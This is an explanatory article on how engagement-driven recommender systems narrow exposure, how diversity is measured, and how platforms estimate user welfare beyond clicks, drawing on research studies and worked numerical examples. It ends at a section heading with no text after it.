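# Modelling engagement and diversity jointly in recommender systems to reduce bias

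## How training on engagement narrows what a recommender shows

A recommender system is software that picks a few items from a large catalogue to show a particular person, such as videos on a home page, songs in a queue or posts in a feed. The first systems, in the late 1990s, relied on similarity, either matching an item's description to a person's profile or recommending what people with similar histories had liked. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) dates the shift towards prediction to the era of the Netflix Prize, a contest in forecasting film ratings that opened in 2006. The central task became estimating a score for every pair of person and item. Matrix factorisation, which became the dominant method, describes each person and each item by a short list of numbers, usually 20 to 100, learned from past behaviour. It multiplies the two lists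 entry by entry and adds up the products, and a high total predicts a good match.

Most services now infer people's interests from engagement, meaning recorded behaviour such as clicks, watch time, saves and shares, rather than from ratings, which few people give. Engagement data are plentiful, but people can engage only with the items they see, and an earlier version of the recommender largely chose those items. Recommendations shape behaviour, and that behaviour trains the next version of the recommender. This feedback loop can narrow what each person sees and concentrate attention on a few items. One proposed remedy is a joint objective, a goal for ranking or training that combines engagement with diversity, the user's longer-term welfare, or both.

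### From catalogue to screen and back

No service can run its best model over a whole catalogue every time somebody opens an app, so recommenders usually work in stages, which Google's course page *Recommendation systems overview* describes. Candidate retrieval narrows the catalogue, on YouTube from billions of videos to hundreds or thousands. Scoring applies a slower, more precise model to these candidates and selects about ten to display. Re-ranking then changes the order, for instance by dropping items the person has disliked or by adding variety.

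X, formerly Twitter, has published much of its code. In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) used that code to trace how the "For You" feed is assembled. The process begins with about 1,700 posts, drawn both from accounts the reader follows and from accounts they do not. Models predict how the reader will react to each post. Filters remove posts that are too old, already seen or flagged as unsafe, and a last step mixes in advertisements. Many of the models and settings are missing from the release, so the code shows the system's structure more clearly than its behaviour on any given day.

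The scoring step turns several kinds of engagement into one number. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, write X's score as

S = Σ wₖ pₖ

where pₖ is the predicted probability of one kind of reaction, such as a reply, and wₖ is its weight. In the code of 2023 a reply had a weight of 13.5, a repost 1.0 and a like 0.5. One extra percentage point of predicted replies therefore counted for as much as 27 points of predicted likes. In August 2026 X published new weights, with 5.0 for a reply. Li and Gao separate the two ingredients: predicting a reaction is forecasting, while setting its weight is a judgement by the platform about what that reaction is worth. Nothing in the sum refers to the other posts on the page. Ten near-copies of one popular post can all score well.

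That is why recommenders usually add variety late in the process. *E2E-GRec* (2025) describes a typical industrial system in which ranking optimises for click-through rate or the time people spend on an item, and re-ranking accounts for diversity, fairness and revenue. Systems are starting to combine some stages. In *OneTrans-V2* (2026), a single neural network handles retrieval, a rough first ranking and the final ranking.

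The system then logs what people did, and engineers retrain the models on the log. A retraining round is one cycle of recommending, collecting responses and retraining.

### What the logs misrepresent

In this literature, "bias" is a statistical term. A log is biased when the behaviour in it differs systematically from how people would behave if everyone had the same chance to react to every item. The term does not refer to political slant or to discrimination against a group of people. The survey *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2020) treats discrimination separately, under the heading of unfairness. Skewed data can contribute to either problem, but a log of cookery videos can be badly skewed without involving either.

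Exposure bias arises because people react only to the items they see. A missing click may mean that the person saw the item and skipped it, or that the item was never shown. A model that treats every missing click as a rejection will lower the scores of items that people never saw.

Selection bias arises when people choose what to rate. Chen and colleagues describe a survey that compared people's ratings of randomly chosen items with the ratings they gave voluntarily. When people chose for themselves, they tended to rate things they liked, and they were more likely to rate what they found particularly good or bad. Position bias comes from the layout of the list. Items near the top get clicks regardless of their merit, partly because readers stop before they reach the bottom and partly because they trust the order.

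Popularity bias is harder to define, and it concerns the recommendations rather than the log. Klimashevskaia, Jannach and colleagues (2023) reviewed 123 papers in *A survey on popularity bias in recommender systems* and found no single definition. Some authors call any emphasis on popular items a bias, while others use the term only when the emphasis is excessive. The second definition is more useful because demand is naturally uneven. Some products are better or cheaper than others, and some songs please more people. Recommending a bestseller to a new user the system knows nothing about is often sensible. Popularity bias, then, is recommending already popular items more than users' own preferences justify. Detecting it requires some evidence of those preferences other than clicks, but clicks are usually the only data available.

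### Two equally appealing items

A small example shows how retraining amplifies a chance difference in clicks. A shop stocks two equally appealing items, A and B, and users click on either one half the times they see it. By luck, A starts with 6 clicks and B with 4. The system ranks items by past clicks, so A takes the top slot, which gets 80 of every 100 views.

In the first round A gains 40 clicks and B gains 10. The totals are now 46 and 14, and A's share of all clicks has risen from 60% to 77%. After the second round the totals are 86 and 24, and the share is 78%. After n rounds A's share is (6 + 40n) / (10 + 50n), which tends to 80%.

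That limit is the share of views that the top slot receives, and it doesn't depend on the items. If B had started with the 6 clicks, B's share would have ended up there instead. Retraining alone doesn't make the gap grow. If the shop had divided views in proportion to clicks, 60 to A and 40 to B, the items would have gained 30 and 20 clicks, and A's share would have stayed at 60%, the level set by the early accident. The gap grows because of ranking, which, as De Pasquale and colleagues observe, turns small differences in score into large differences in visibility.

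Each round brings in 50 clicks however the shop divides the 100 views, so a team that watches only total engagement will not see the narrowing.

The example also shows why the definition of popularity bias matters. Chen and colleagues define it as recommending popular items more often than their popularity would warrant. After two rounds, A has 78% of the clicks, so a shop that gave A 78% of the views would not be biased by this definition. But A's recorded popularity is partly a product of the loop. Shoppers like both items equally, so the shop favours A heavily relative to their preferences.

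### What the early simulations found

Outsiders can seldom observe a real service over many rounds of retraining, so much of the early evidence comes from simulated users. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated communities of 100 users with fixed tastes. Each item has a true utility for each user, which measures how good it would be for that person, and users know 98% of this utility on average before they choose. Ten new items arrive at each step, and each user chooses one item based on its known utility multiplied by a weight of n to the power −0.8, where n is the item's rank in the list. A user will therefore choose the tenth item over the first only if its known utility is more than about six times as high.

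The authors compared six recommenders. Four represented real methods, which were ranking by popularity, matching item attributes, following the choices of friends, and matrix factorisation. The other two were included for comparison, one using a random order and the other an "ideal" order by true utility. In one set of runs, the system trained once, after 50 steps, and ran for 50 more. In the other, it started training after 10 steps and retrained at each of the remaining 90.

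They mainly studied homogenisation, in which different users' consumption becomes more alike. They measured it with the Jaccard index, the number of items two users have both consumed divided by the number that either has consumed. Two people with ten items each, five of them shared, score 5/15, or a third. Some overlap is healthy because people with similar tastes should consume similar things, so the researchers subtracted the overlap that the ideal recommender produced.

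Recommenders trained only once pushed similar users' consumption slightly closer together than ideal utility required, and this excess soon faded. With repeated training, every recommender except the random one produced an excess that kept growing over the rounds, with no matching gain in utility. Users who got less utility tended to be those whose consumption had converged most with their nearest neighbour's.

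Chaney and colleagues also computed the Gini coefficient of consumption, which is 0 when all items get equal attention and nears 1 when one item gets it all. They found that one recommender can make consumption more unequal than another without making users more alike. Matrix factorisation and attribute matching homogenised users to a similar degree, but matrix factorisation spread consumption much less evenly over the items.

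The comparison between training once and retraining is the most informative result here, although the start-up periods also differed. The assumption that users already know 98% of an item's value is somewhat doubtful. It means that a recommender can add little to what users know but can easily mislead them. If the catalogue's items were unfamiliar, recommendations might do more good relative to the harm.

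That model keeps users' tastes fixed, so the loop changes only what they pick. In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019) let tastes change in response to what the system shows. They study whether a user's interest degenerates, meaning that it moves without limit from where it began. In weak degeneracy, the interest keeps reaching new extremes but may swing back in between. In strong degeneracy, it moves away and does not return. The danger is reinforcement, in which seeing an item the user likes makes them like it more, and so more likely to click on it again.

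In a toy model from De Pasquale and colleagues, a person's interest in a topic is a number x between 0 and 1. The system shows content of stance r = 1 if x is above one half and r = 0 otherwise, and after each showing the interest becomes (1 − α)x + αr. With α = 0.1, two people who start at 0.55 and 0.45 reach about 0.84 and 0.16 after ten steps and keep moving toward 1 and 0. If the system instead picks a random stance one time in five, interests fluctuate and the gap between such people grows less. In this model the random picks also reduce engagement, because by assumption people engage most with content that matches their interests.

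Jiang and colleagues tested five recommenders on 100 items, showing five at a time, over 5,000 steps. The systems differed in how fast users' interest degenerated. The proposed remedies were to keep exploring at random for as long as the system runs and to keep enlarging the pool of candidates. However, the results all assume that seeing items reinforces interest in them. People also get bored, and a model in which the tenth similar video appeals less than the first could behave quite differently.

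Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2020), in *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems*, started with about a million real ratings of 3,706 films by 6,040 users of the film site MovieLens. They ran three recommenders for 20 rounds. One recommended the most popular films a user had not yet rated, one relied on users with similar ratings, and the third, BPR, was a form of matrix factorisation trained to rank the films a user had chosen above the rest. In each round, simulated users accepted some recommendations, and these joined the training data. The average popularity of the recommended films rose under all three methods, and the share of the catalogue that appeared in any user's list fell, most sharply under BPR.

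The paper also gives a short formal argument. Suppose the data hold D ratings whose films have an average popularity of P, and the system recommends films that are more popular than that by θ. If users accept K recommendations, the new average is

P + Kθ / (D + K)

and the next round starts from this higher base. The pace depends on how much of the data is new. If each of the 6,040 users accepted one film, the average would move by only 0.6% of θ in a round. The argument takes for granted that θ stays positive, so it explains how an existing tilt spreads and leaves open where the tilt comes from.

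Women were the minority in these data and had given about a quarter of the ratings. Over the rounds, the mix of genres in women's profiles moved towards that of the original population, which men dominated, and it changed more than the men's mix did. The procedure treated men and women the same, so women's smaller share of the data was enough to produce this difference. Mansoury and colleagues stress that the system's record of people's tastes changed, not the tastes themselves. Their simulation also makes the feedback loop about as strong as possible, because users accept films according to rank alone, whether or not the films suit them, and find films only through the recommender. The direction of the effect is therefore more credible than its size.

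In a large field test at a North American retailer, cited by Klimashevskaia and colleagues, a recommender raised sales of niche products but raised sales of popular ones by more, so sales became less diverse overall. In newer simulations by Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (*The Diversity Paradox revisited*, 2026), which retrain recommenders on records of purchases and listening, each person's consumption also becomes less varied over time.

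### Valuing variety and correcting the data

If the loop rewards only engagement, the recommender stays varied only where variety brings in clicks. Designers can reward variety directly in the objective, or correct the data so that items do not seem more appealing just because they were shown more often. The example of the shop with two items shows how these remedies differ.

A recommender that values variety might give A and B the top slot in alternate rounds, so that their views even out. Correcting the data means dividing each item's clicks by its views. Over the first two rounds, A got 80 clicks from 160 views and B got 20 from 40, so both have a rate of one half and A's lead disappears. Chaney and colleagues weighted the data in a similar way and found, in a preliminary test, that this could both raise utility and reduce homogenisation. A recommender can also show a small share of items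 at random and learn from how users react to them.

Corrected data would show the shopkeeper that A and B are equally good, but one of them would still have to go first. De Pasquale and colleagues make the same point about real systems, where even a perfect prediction of what people like does not determine how to divide attention. Splitting views evenly ignores quality. Suppose only 30% of the people who saw B clicked on it. Dividing 100 views equally would then bring 40 clicks, against 50 from showing A alone. Whether the ten lost clicks are worth it depends on what shoppers gain from seeing B, which even a corrected click log does not measure.

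## Choosing a measure of diversity that matches the bias

A shop willing to lose ten clicks for more variety needs a way to measure variety. Researchers have proposed many measures, and one can rise while another falls on the same data. *What is Media Diversity and Do Recommender Systems Have It?* (Bengani, Stray and Thorburn, 2023) describes a Spotify experiment in which personalised podcast recommendations made individual listeners' streams 11.5% less diverse, while diversity across all listeners rose by almost 6%. This result would be a failure to someone worried about listeners hearing a narrow range of podcasts, but a success to someone worried about obscure podcasters being overlooked.

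The figure that fell measures individual diversity, or the variety of items one person sees or consumes. The figure that rose measures collective diversity, or how evenly all users' combined attention spreads over the catalogue. Either kind of diversity can refer to exposure (what the system shows a person) or consumption (what the person then clicks, watches or buys).

Diversity of consumption can differ even when diversity of exposure is the same. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Personal Characteristics Shape User Exploration of Diverse Movie Recommendations*, gave each of 100 people a list of 12 films, six from genres the person had said they liked and six from other genres. A single chatbot character explained the films to half the participants, and three characters with different tastes explained them to the other half. The group with three characters chose films from a broader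 mix of genres, although the lists had the same make-up in both groups.

The right measure also depends on which attribute should vary. Recommendations can cover many topics but all come from one publisher, or come from many publishers that take the same view of a story. Bengani and colleagues cite a six-day audit of Google News in Germany in which eleven outlets supplied 86% of the articles. Counting topics would not have revealed this concentration. Variety of genres also doesn't guarantee variety of creators, since a playlist can span many genres and still give new artists no exposure.

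### Measuring one person's list

A hypothetical music service has four users and four songs, A to D. In January each user plays a different song twice. In February every user plays A once and B once. The simplest measure of individual diversity, the number of distinct items per person, rises from 1 to 2.

Counting items ignores how alike they are. Intra-list distance, the most widely used measure, takes the average dissimilarity over all pairs of items in a list:

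ILD(L) = Σ d(i, j) / (|L| (|L| − 1))

Here |L| is the number of items, the sum runs over every ordered pair of different items, and d(i, j) is usually 1 minus a similarity score between 0 and 1. If a list has two crime novels that are 0.2 apart and a cookbook that is 0.9 from each, its intra-list distance is 0.67. In the music example, each user's February list has an intra-list distance of d(A, B), which is close to 0 if A and B are two remixes of the same track. Some papers report the reverse quantity, intra-list similarity. *Intra-list similarity and human diversity perceptions of recommendations* (Jesse, Bauer and Jannach, 2022) notes that an influential 2005 version summed the similarities instead of averaging them, so its values also depend on the length of the list.

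Intra-list distance, the average distance between pairs of items in a list, can favour extremes. Suppose ten news articles sit on a political scale from 0 to 1, and the distance between two articles is the gap between their positions. Five articles at each end give an intra-list distance of 0.56, while ten spread evenly along the scale give 0.41. A system that maximised intra-list distance would therefore leave out articles from the middle of the scale. *Adaptive Quality-Diversity Trade-offs for Large-Scale Batch Recommendation* (2026) cites 2024 work in which Mironov and Prokhorenkova listed the properties a good diversity measure should have and found that the known measures lacked them.

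Where items have category labels, entropy measures how evenly a list spreads over the categories:

H = −Σ p(c) ln p(c)

where p(c) is the share of items in category c. A list from one genre scores 0, and a list split equally among four genres scores ln 4, or 1.39. If one genre takes 97% and three others take 1% each, the score is only 0.17, although the list still contains four genres. Raising e to the power H turns the score into a number of equally common categories, which is 4 for the even list and about 1.2 for the lopsided one. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, the entropy of the chosen films was 0.76 with one character and 0.92 with three, or roughly 2.1 and 2.5 genres. That figure describes the choices of a whole group. When Zhou and colleagues computed entropy for each participant separately, they found no significant difference, so there is no clear evidence that any one person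 chose more widely.

Entropy is highest for an even mix, whether or not the person wants one. Calibration instead asks how closely the mix of recommendations matches the mix in the person's history. The usual yardstick, which can also guide re-ranking, is the Kullback-Leibler distance:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(c) ln (p(c) / q(c))

where p is the history and q the recommendations. It is 0 when the two mixes are identical. For someone whose viewing is 70% drama and 30% comedy, a list with 90% drama and 10% comedy scores 0.15, and an even split scores 0.08. A list with no comedy at all scores infinity, so engineers add a small amount to every share or use a related measure, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which stays finite.

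A large distance means that the recommendations differ from a person's history, but they could be either broader or narrower than it. Dattawad, Daffara and Ceron (2025), in *Leveraging Media Frames to Improve Normative Diversity in News Recommendations*, reordered news by "frame", the angle an article takes on its story, such as economics, crime or morality. On data from the Danish newspaper *Ekstra Bladet*, the divergence between the frames in readers' histories and those in their recommendations was 63 on a scale of 100 without any adjustment. At full strength, favouring unfamiliar frames raised it to 65, and favouring familiar ones raised it to 66.

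A small distance can also mislead. If a service has shown someone only football, a list containing only football will match that person's record perfectly.

### Measuring the whole audience

Catalogue coverage is the number of distinct items the system recommends to anyone, divided by the number it could recommend. If the music service recommended exactly what its users played, coverage fell from 4/4 in January to 2/4 in February. *Diverse personalized recommendations with uncertainty from implicit preference data* (2019) points out that random recommendations can score very high on coverage, and offers a variant that counts a recommended item only if at least one user clicked on it. Both versions count an item shown once the same as an item shown a million times.

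The Gini coefficient takes those amounts into account:

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2 n² x̄)

where xᵢ is the number of times people consumed item i, n is the number of items and x̄ is the average of the xᵢ. In January every song gets two plays, so all the differences are zero and G = 0. In February the plays are 4, 4, 0 and 0. Eight of the 16 ordered pairs differ by 4, which gives 32 / (2 × 16 × 2) = 0.5. The maximum for four items is 0.75, when one song gets every play.

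The Gini coefficient has to include the items that nobody consumed. Without C and D, February's plays are 4 and 4, and the coefficient is 0 again. Similarly, the individual version that Barlacchi and colleagues use covers only the items already in a user's own history, so in the example it stays at 0 in both months, even though each user has gone from one song to two. It can also fall when a user merely replays the same songs more evenly, which is how Barlacchi and colleagues interpret the result for one recommender on Last.fm listening data.

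Average recommendation popularity, the figure that rose in the film simulation by Mansoury and colleagues, is easier to read:

ARP = (1/|U|) Σᵤ (1/|Lᵤ|) Σ pop(i)

Average popularity is the mean popularity of the items in each user u's list Lᵤ, averaged over all users U. The review *Recommender Systems* (2012) measures an item's popularity by its number of links to users. If popularity is each song's number of listeners in the same month, the average rises from 1 in January to 4 in February. A team that fixed its popularity counts in January, when each song had one listener, would get 1 in both months and miss the change.

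None of these collective measures shows whether users are becoming alike. For that, researchers take the Jaccard index, the overlap measure from Chaney and colleagues' simulations, and average it over all pairs of users:

J(u, v) = |Iᵤ ∩ Iᵥ| / |Iᵤ ∪ Iᵥ|

where Iᵤ is the set of items user u has consumed. The average is 0 in January, when no two users share a song, and 1 in February, when all four have the same two. Suppose that in March every user plays all four songs once. Coverage returns to 100% and the Gini coefficient to 0, but the average Jaccard index stays at 1.

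Between January and February, each person's listening became more varied, but half the catalogue lost its audience and the users became indistinguishable from one another. A team that measured only the number of songs per person would report this as an improvement. Some simulated recommenders also increase individual diversity while reducing collective diversity.

### Which measure for which harm

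The table pairs each harm with measures that can reveal it and with measures that can look healthy while it happens.

| Harm | Measures that can reveal it | Measures that can miss it |
|---|---|---|
| One person's interests narrow | Entropy or number of categories in what that person consumes over weeks or months | Intra-list distance of a single list; any collective measure |
| Attention concentrates on hits | Gini coefficient over the whole catalogue; coverage; average popularity | Distinct items per person; intra-list distance |
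| Users grow alike | Average Jaccard similarity, compared with the overlap that their tastes would justify | Gini coefficient; coverage |
| People see few opposing views | Share of each viewpoint, compared with a stated target | Entropy over topics; number of sources |

Narrowing takes time, and a person can get a well-mixed list every day that draws on the same few categories. *Full-stage Diversified Recommendation* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) therefore compares a week of exposure with a month of it, using records from about 66,000 users of a short-video platform. The platform has more than 300 second-level video categories, and users saw only a small part of them. For each user, the paper reports the Jaccard index between the categories seen in the first week and those seen in the whole month. Many users scored close to 1, and most of the rest were around 0.7. Since the week is part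 of the month, a score of 0.7 means three further weeks added only about four new categories for every ten the person had already seen. These figures describe exposure, so they don't show how much of the narrowness users would have chosen for themselves.

Opposing views are the hardest case, because someone has to decide what a fair mix would be. *Informfully Recommenders* (2025), a software framework for news research, includes five measures that draw on theories of democracy. Calibration compares recommendations with the reader's history, and fragmentation measures how much the stories differ between readers. The other three measure emotional tone (activation), the balance of viewpoints (representation) and the presence of minority groups (alternative voices). Most of the five compare the recommendations with a reference mix, and choosing that mix is a political decision. Dattawad and colleagues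 acknowledge that the target could be the proportions in the available articles or equal shares. If nine in ten available articles take one side, a list with the same proportions may never show a reader a good argument for the other side.

### When the labels are wrong

Most of these measures rely on labels, which can be too broad or too narrow. On the platform that Li and colleagues studied, a drumming video is labelled, from broadest to narrowest, "Music", "Musical instrument" and "Drum kit". A feed that alternates between drumming, opera and guitar lessons has an entropy of 0 at the broadest level, because every video is labelled "Music". At the narrowest level, a feed of almost interchangeable clips can look diverse.

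Labels may also describe something other than what the researcher intends. In the dataset that Dattawad and colleagues used from the Brazilian media group Globo, one of two in their study, the news "categories" are mostly names of Brazilian states, so entropy over them would measure geographic spread. Topic is also a poor substitute for viewpoint. On a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect), the association between an article's category and its frame was 0.25 in the Brazilian data and 0.33 in the Danish data, so spreading a list across categories would vary its frames only a little.

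Measuring frames directly adds a new source of error, because a language model has to assign them. The model was right 67% of the time on American test articles and 53% on a set of 300 Portuguese ones. It did particularly badly on morality, fairness and quality of life, which together cover 53% of the Danish articles and 40% of the Brazilian ones. Random mistakes make a uniform list look varied, since ten articles with the same frame will receive several different labels.

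### Variety that people do not notice

Concentrating recommendations on hits can hurt creators even if no listener notices. But if the aim is to relieve boredom, people have to notice the variety, and several studies have compared computed diversity with perceived diversity.

Jesse and colleagues ran four studies with 531 valid participants, each of whom judged three lists of seven films or seven recipes. In two of the studies, the researchers computed similarity from patterns in users' ratings. This measure matched perceived diversity for films, with a correlation of −0.39 between a list's computed similarity and its perceived diversity among 223 participants. The 195 participants who judged recipes saw no reliable difference between the recommended lists, and only a deliberately repetitive set of muffin recipes stood out. In the other two studies, the researchers computed similarity from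 descriptions. Comparing ingredients and cooking directions matched perceived diversity for recipes (58 participants), but comparing genres did not match it for films (55 participants).

The finding that genre failed as a measure is the least certain of these results, because the sample was small and the ratings moved in the expected direction, from 4.1 out of 5 for the most varied list to 3.8 for the least varied. The result is still surprising because participants named genre most often when the researchers asked how they judged films. Even where a measure worked, people did not distinguish lists with low similarity from lists with medium similarity.

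In *User Perceptions of Diversity in Recommender Systems* (Dokoupil, Boratto and Peska, 2024), 216 valid participants dragged lists of eight films or books along a scale from least to most diverse. The system had built the lists with different weights on diversity. The difference in weight between two lists had a correlation of 0.30 with the difference participants perceived, and participants put 62% of pairs in the expected order, compared with 50% for guessing. The study also combined six diversity measures with a score for how poorly a list fitted the person's tastes. Even when all seven ranked the same list as more diverse, participants disagreed with that ranking in 28% of cases.

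The best measure of diversity depended on what people were asked to judge. When Dokoupil and colleagues showed three lists and asked which was the most diverse, 101 people picked the one built from genres, 72 the one built from plot summaries and 43 the one built from rating patterns. But people were better at telling a small amount of diversity from a large one when it was based on rating patterns than when it was based on genres. They were also somewhat more likely to call a list diverse if it suited them less, perhaps because a poor match feels like variety. A team that relied on surveys alone could therefore reward bad recommendations.

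People also mean different things by "diversity". When asked what diverse recommendations are, 59% of these participants chose a varied selection within the list, and 33% chose items unlike those they had consumed before. Intra-list distance fits only the first answer. But these answers don't explain the disagreement over particular lists, since people who gave the second answer judged the lists much as the others did. Background may matter more in some fields. In *Perceptions of Diversity in Electronic Music* (2021), participants listened to two sets of tracks and said which was more diverse. According to Jesse and colleagues, the computed measures best matched the judgments of listeners aged 18 to 35 from Western, educated societies.

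### Variety that people do not want

Someone playing sad songs after a break-up probably doesn't want a cheerful one in the middle. The primer *Recommender Systems* (2023) summarises earlier user studies in which more diversity could raise satisfaction, but too many unfamiliar items could lower it. *Beyond accuracy measures* (Ping, Li and Zhu, 2024) analysed data from NetEase Cloud Music, a large Chinese streaming service, and found that more diverse lists of music videos were associated with lower engagement. The relationship was positive for users who also made videos, possibly because they were looking for ideas. Because the study used existing records, the two groups may differ in other ways that matter.

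Recommendations can become more varied without seeming worse to users. The survey *Calibrated Recommendations* (2025) describes an online study with 500 participants in which well-tuned calibration achieved this by steering people towards films that were not blockbusters.

One option is to let users choose how much diversity they get. *Beyond Centralization* (2026) reports a trial in which users could switch a more diverse ranking on or off. They clicked on 65.4% of recommendations under the standard ranking and 62.1% under the diverse one, and the paper concludes that diversity works best as an option users control. That may be right, but the 3.3-point gap is weak evidence for it, because people can click less on an unfamiliar mix and still be glad they saw it.

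## Estimating what users value beyond the next click

User welfare is how good the recommendations are for a person by that person's own considered judgement. Logs don't record welfare, so designers have to infer it from behaviour, and clicks are the behaviour they see most. Even if a company wants only to please its users, clicks can mislead it for two reasons. People sometimes choose things they would rather not have chosen, and even when they choose well, a count of clicks doesn't show how much each choice was worth to them.

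### Choosing what one does not want

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) starts with the example of a bowl of potato chips at a party. A guest who empties the bowl may love chips, or may hope the host will take the bowl away. A host who judges only by the empty bowl will refill it either way.

Their model gives each user two sets of preferences. Impulsive preferences react to the item on the screen, while considered preferences, which the authors treat as what the person really wants, weigh the visit against other uses of the time. After each item, the user still has a considered interest in more with probability q. With probability p the item appeals to impulse, and the user then carries on to the next one without stopping to decide. An item is worth v on average while the considered interest lasts and nothing afterwards, and it always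 costs W, the value of doing something else. The expected session length T and the expected welfare S are

T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first term in each line covers the items the user wanted, and the second covers the items that impulse added. The user also decides whether to open the app based on considered preferences, so a user who expects S to be negative stays away.

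With v = 2, W = 1, q = 0.8 and no impulsive pull, a session lasts five items and welfare is 5. If the platform moves to content with p = 0.8, sessions grow to nine items and welfare falls to 1. At p = 5/6, sessions reach ten items and welfare falls to zero. With any more pull, the user quits altogether. A platform that measured only session length would see steady improvement until the user suddenly left. If the platform had instead found content that held people's considered interest for longer, with q = 8/9 and p = 0, sessions would also last nine items, but welfare would be 9.

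Engagement can be a misleading guide to welfare even when users don't act on impulse. A long series of tutorials with q = 0.9 and v = 1.2 produces sessions of ten items and a welfare of 2, while a short, good tutorial with q = 0.5 and v = 3 produces sessions of two items and a welfare of 4. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, in their model, maximising engagement and maximising welfare favour different content only when the most engaging content has either more impulsive pull than the best content, or a longer span and a lower value. If no content has much pull and all of it is about equally valuable, maximising engagement comes close to maximising welfare.

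In this model, a feed that mixes several sources at random has the weighted average of their p, q and v. Adding celebrity gossip to a feed of science videos makes it more varied, but if gossip is more compulsive, the feed also becomes harder to stop watching. Variety improves welfare here only when the added material is better or less compulsive than what it replaces.

### When a click hides how much an item is worth

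*The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) models users who always pick what is best for them. In this model, engagement is still a poor measure of what users value. On each visit, a user sees two items and takes the better one, or neither. Popular items are worth 1 to everybody. Niche items are worth (1 − f)/f to a small fraction f of users, the fans, and −1 to everyone else, so their average value is zero. If fans are 1% of users, each values a niche item at 99. All these values vary slightly at random from visit to visit.

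With two popular items on the screen, people click on something in 84% of visits. If the system swaps one for a niche item, people who aren't fans of it click in only 76% of visits. Fans click almost every time, but that is a gain of at most 16 percentage points, and fans are rare. Engagement also counts a click the same whether the user loves the item or merely tolerates it. If fans are rare enough, recommending only popular items forever provably maximises engagement. This is popularity bias in the strict sense, because the fans' own preferences would justify different recommendations.

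How rare fans must be before a platform stops looking for them depends on how far ahead it plans. The platform can find them by showing each user a niche item on about one visit, because a fan almost never turns one down and a single refusal is enough to rule a user out. If 1% of users are fans, one fan's extra clicks would take about 60 visits to make up for the clicks lost on the other 99 users. A company that planned that far ahead would look for the fans even if it cared only about engagement.

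The paper's alternative policy starts with one item of each type and drops the niche item once a user's choices suggest that they are not a fan of it. For a platform that values each visit 10% less than the one before, engagement falls by 1.2% and average welfare rises by 51.1%. If the discount is 1%, engagement falls by only 0.12% and welfare rises by 53.4%. The policy doesn't measure welfare and relies instead on what users choose when offered both types.

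The gain in welfare goes entirely to the fans, and it depends heavily on the assumption that the rarer the fans are, the more they value niche items. If the same 1% valued a niche item only three times as much as a popular one, average welfare would rise by about 1% at best. There is also only one kind of niche item, and with fifty the search would take much longer. In simulations with other distributions of value, Besbes and colleagues also found a small loss of clicks and a large gain in welfare, as long as few people liked the niche items.

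The remedy also assumes that users' choices reflect what they value. If users choose on impulse, as in the chip model, a trial period will reveal the most tempting items. A platform that suspects this needs evidence other than users' choices.

### Signals other than clicks

Platforms can ask users directly, through short surveys in the feed with questions such as how interested the reader is in a particular post. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024) came out of a day-long workshop with 18 participants, including staff from seven large platforms. According to *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025), the group agreed that many platforms already predict survey answers and use the predictions in ranking, and that this can improve retention, meaning whether users come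 back over the following days or weeks. This is testimony from people with access to internal experiments that outsiders can't check.

Surveys produce far less data than clicks, so for almost every item a model has to predict the user's answer. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using the few real answers to check whether engagement is a safe target. A platform could ask people how much time they want to spend and compare their answers with the time they actually spend. In the example with p = 0.8, users would want five items but watch nine. The platform could also ask how satisfied people are after sessions of different lengths. If satisfaction rises with length and then falls, the content is probably good but hard to stop watching.

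Controls such as "Show less" let users state a preference without waiting for a survey. But people seldom use them, and Milli and colleagues cite studies in which users with such controls still struggled to make their recommendations match what they said they wanted. Hiding or reporting a post expresses a stronger objection, but users rarely do either, and neither action shows what they would have liked instead. The log also doesn't record whether someone hid a post because it was hostile or because it made a fair argument for the other side.

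Some kinds of engagement reflect people's values better than others. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared the values that 715 American users of X said they held, such as tradition or caring for others, with the values expressed by posts in their feeds, collected in autumn 2024. Users' values had an average rank correlation of 0.30 with those of the accounts they followed, but −0.15 with those of the posts that the ranking promoted.

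Likes and reposts also correlated with people's stated values, at between 0.22 and 0.41 depending on the action and the user's party. The correlation for replies was −0.07 among Democrats and 0.06 among Republicans, perhaps because people reply to posts that annoy them. Yet X's 2023 code weighted replies far more heavily than likes. The evidence on replies is thin, since the data on personal engagement cover 961 actions by 149 people and replies were only 6.8% of engagement. Epstein and colleagues also did not test whether angry replies cause the mismatch, leaving that to later work.

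Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, treat value as a hidden quantity that several kinds of behaviour reflect imperfectly, and estimate it from all of them together. They ran this model on data from millions of Twitter users and judged the results qualitatively. Designers who use the method first have to define value. The niche-item model depends on how much a user values an item, but Besbes and colleagues note that this method estimates only whether the user values it.

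Saving an item for later takes more deliberation than watching one to the end, but people never return to many of the things they save. Jiang, Ordorica and colleagues (2025), in *Save, Revisit, Retain*, therefore studied what users did after saving images, called Pins, on Pinterest. Users reopened about 9% of their saved Pins within a week. The team trained a ranking model to predict which Pins users would save and later revisit. In a two-month test with 24 million users, the number of active users rose by 0.1%.

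People who returned to a saved Pin sooner were more active over the following month, but early returns may not have caused that activity. The Pinterest team notes that active users may just come back sooner. Some topics, particularly visually attractive ones, also get more returns than others, so the signal may undervalue a recipe that somebody cooked once and enjoyed.

Retention is closer to what companies ultimately want. But it can only be measured after a delay, most recommendations have no visible effect on it, and nobody can say which of several hundred items brought a person back. So engineers look for a proxy reward, an early signal they can use in place of retention.

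### What Twitter users said they wanted

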